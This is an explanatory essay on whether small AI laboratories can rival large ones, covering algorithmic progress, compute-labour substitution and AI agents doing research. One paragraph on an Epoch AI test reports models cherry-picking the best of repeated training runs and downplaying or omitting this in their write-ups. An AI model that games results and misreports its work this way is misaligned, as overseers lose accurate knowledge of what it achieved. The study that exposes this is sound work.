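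### Why a small laboratory can gain by being different

Suppose everyone agrees that scaling will lead to general intelligence, and that the first company to get there will receive a payoff of 1,000. A large laboratory using the standard method has a 30% chance of being first, while a small one with a tenth of the compute has a 1% chance. Either could instead spend its budget on an unusual method that has a 5% chance of giving it a decisive lead.

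| Laboratory | Expected earnings, standard method | Expected earnings, unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 | 50 |
| Small | 10 | 50 |

Even if a small laboratory and a large one agree that scaling works, only the small one should try an unusual method. OpenAI was in the small laboratory's position in 2019, when scaling was the unusual method.

The advantage disappears if large rivals can copy a discovery quickly. If there is an 80% chance that they copy it before the small laboratory can profit, the unusual method is worth only 5% × 20% × 1,000 = 10, the same as the standard one. This may be one reason SSI says so little about its work. Being copied would matter less if the small laboratory sold itself to a larger one.

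These strategies are also more likely to succeed if large companies neglect new ideas, as Langford says Microsoft AI did. But OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer to study new designs for AI models, and Google DeepMind and Meta are building their own world models. Demis Hassabis has put the chance that AI still needs "one or two big ideas" at roughly 50%. A large company that shares his view has good reason to spend some of its compute looking for those ideas, and could then scale up whatever it found.

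### Whether ideas can replace compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match the results of an old one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), their estimates imply that the compute needed for the same result fell by a factor of about 22,000 over that period. In the 2025 paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of this saving.

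Gundlach and colleagues first tested the period's main inventions in small models, and could account for a compute saving of less than 10-fold. Other inventions described in the literature multiplied that by less than 10, for a total saving below 100-fold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design for language models, at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage grew too. By extending these trends, they could explain a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

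Suppose an old and a new design have the same loss at some small amount of compute, and the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.04 for the old design and 0.05 for the new one. If the new design then uses *m* times that amount of compute, the old one needs *m*^0.25 times as much compute as the new one to match its loss.

| Compute used by the new design, relative to where the two are equal | Saving compared with the old design |
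|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8-fold |
| 10,000 times | 10-fold |
| 100 million times | 100-fold |

A small laboratory that invented the new design might see only a 1.8-fold saving, while a company that trained it at the largest scale would get 100-fold. The laboratory might not realise what it had found, because an improvement whose saving does not grow with scale could also save 1.8-fold. Most improvements seem to be of that kind. Gundlach and colleagues found little change in slope for many of the other inventions they tested, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017. The 6,930-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, and the slopes are as hard to measure here as in any other scaling law.

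Discovering a method can take much less compute than exploiting it. Google trained the largest model in its 2017 transformer paper on eight chips in three and a half days, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 later needed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than training GPT-2 took, or with only eight H100 chips. But among the methods that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled each year. His estimates also leave out the compute spent on ideas that nobody adopted.

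Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances of recent years, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. It thinks laboratories with less compute will probably be slow to find new methods. OpenAI and Google also employed many of the best researchers, so their record can't show how much compute contributed to these advances.

Economists would ask how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is the amount of research labour and C the compute for experiments, a common formula for the rate of progress is

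P = (½ × L^r + ½ × C^r)^(1/r), where σ = 1 / (1 − r)

If σ is high, more research labour can make up for a lack of compute, and vice versa. If σ is near zero, progress needs both, and whichever is scarcer limits it. The table shows what happens if research labour grows 1,000-fold, perhaps because AI does the work, while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in the rate of progress |
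|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | about 2-fold |
| Near 0 | almost none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58. Another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, gave a figure close to zero. The data fit either version, so they don't show whether a brilliant team could make up for a shortage of chips. Ho and Whitfill later wrote that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and called for experiments.

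In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the chips and made up about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for compute. But the replacement experiments may have been less valuable, and having many experiments to run does not mean having the kind of idea Sutskever is looking for.

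### Whether compute can buy ideas

Laboratories can now use compute to run AI agents that do research. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives figures for October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

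Agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. As of August, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than agents at coming up with ideas.

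In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether agents could invent a training method without human help. They chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

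On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's method also seemed to be a copy of earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If chance moves a score by about 1 point either way (one standard deviation), the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 2 points too high. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted its own repeats.

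Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better, but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 gave up trying to rebuild it after several failed experiments. Agents therefore have trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. The test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

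Agents do better when the goal is easy to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged AI assistance to be the likely main cause. METR did not test that judgement in a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence from the public version.

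*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar pattern in a project by Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, who let agents adjust a training program on their own. The agents found useful changes to its settings, but Karpathy thought they were "cagey" about open-ended ideas. One of their improvements was a new random seed, which may have helped only by luck. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the claim in its title on two case studies.

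Speeding up part of research has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 60% of a researcher's time and agents make it 100 times faster, the other 40% takes as long as before, so the researcher gets only about 2.5 times as much done. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman makes this point in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says research still gets held up wherever models have poor judgment or can't check their own work.

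Small laboratories can afford AI agents. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Giving the same amount to each of the 33 people listed on LinkedIn as working at SSI would cost about $20 million a year, less than 1% of the $7 billion SSI had raised before Nvidia's investment. SSI would find it much harder to match the chips OpenAI can use to test its agents' suggestions, or to get access to OpenAI's unreleased models. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the benefit of using AI for research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Large laboratories could then pull further ahead of small ones even if the gap in compute stayed the same.
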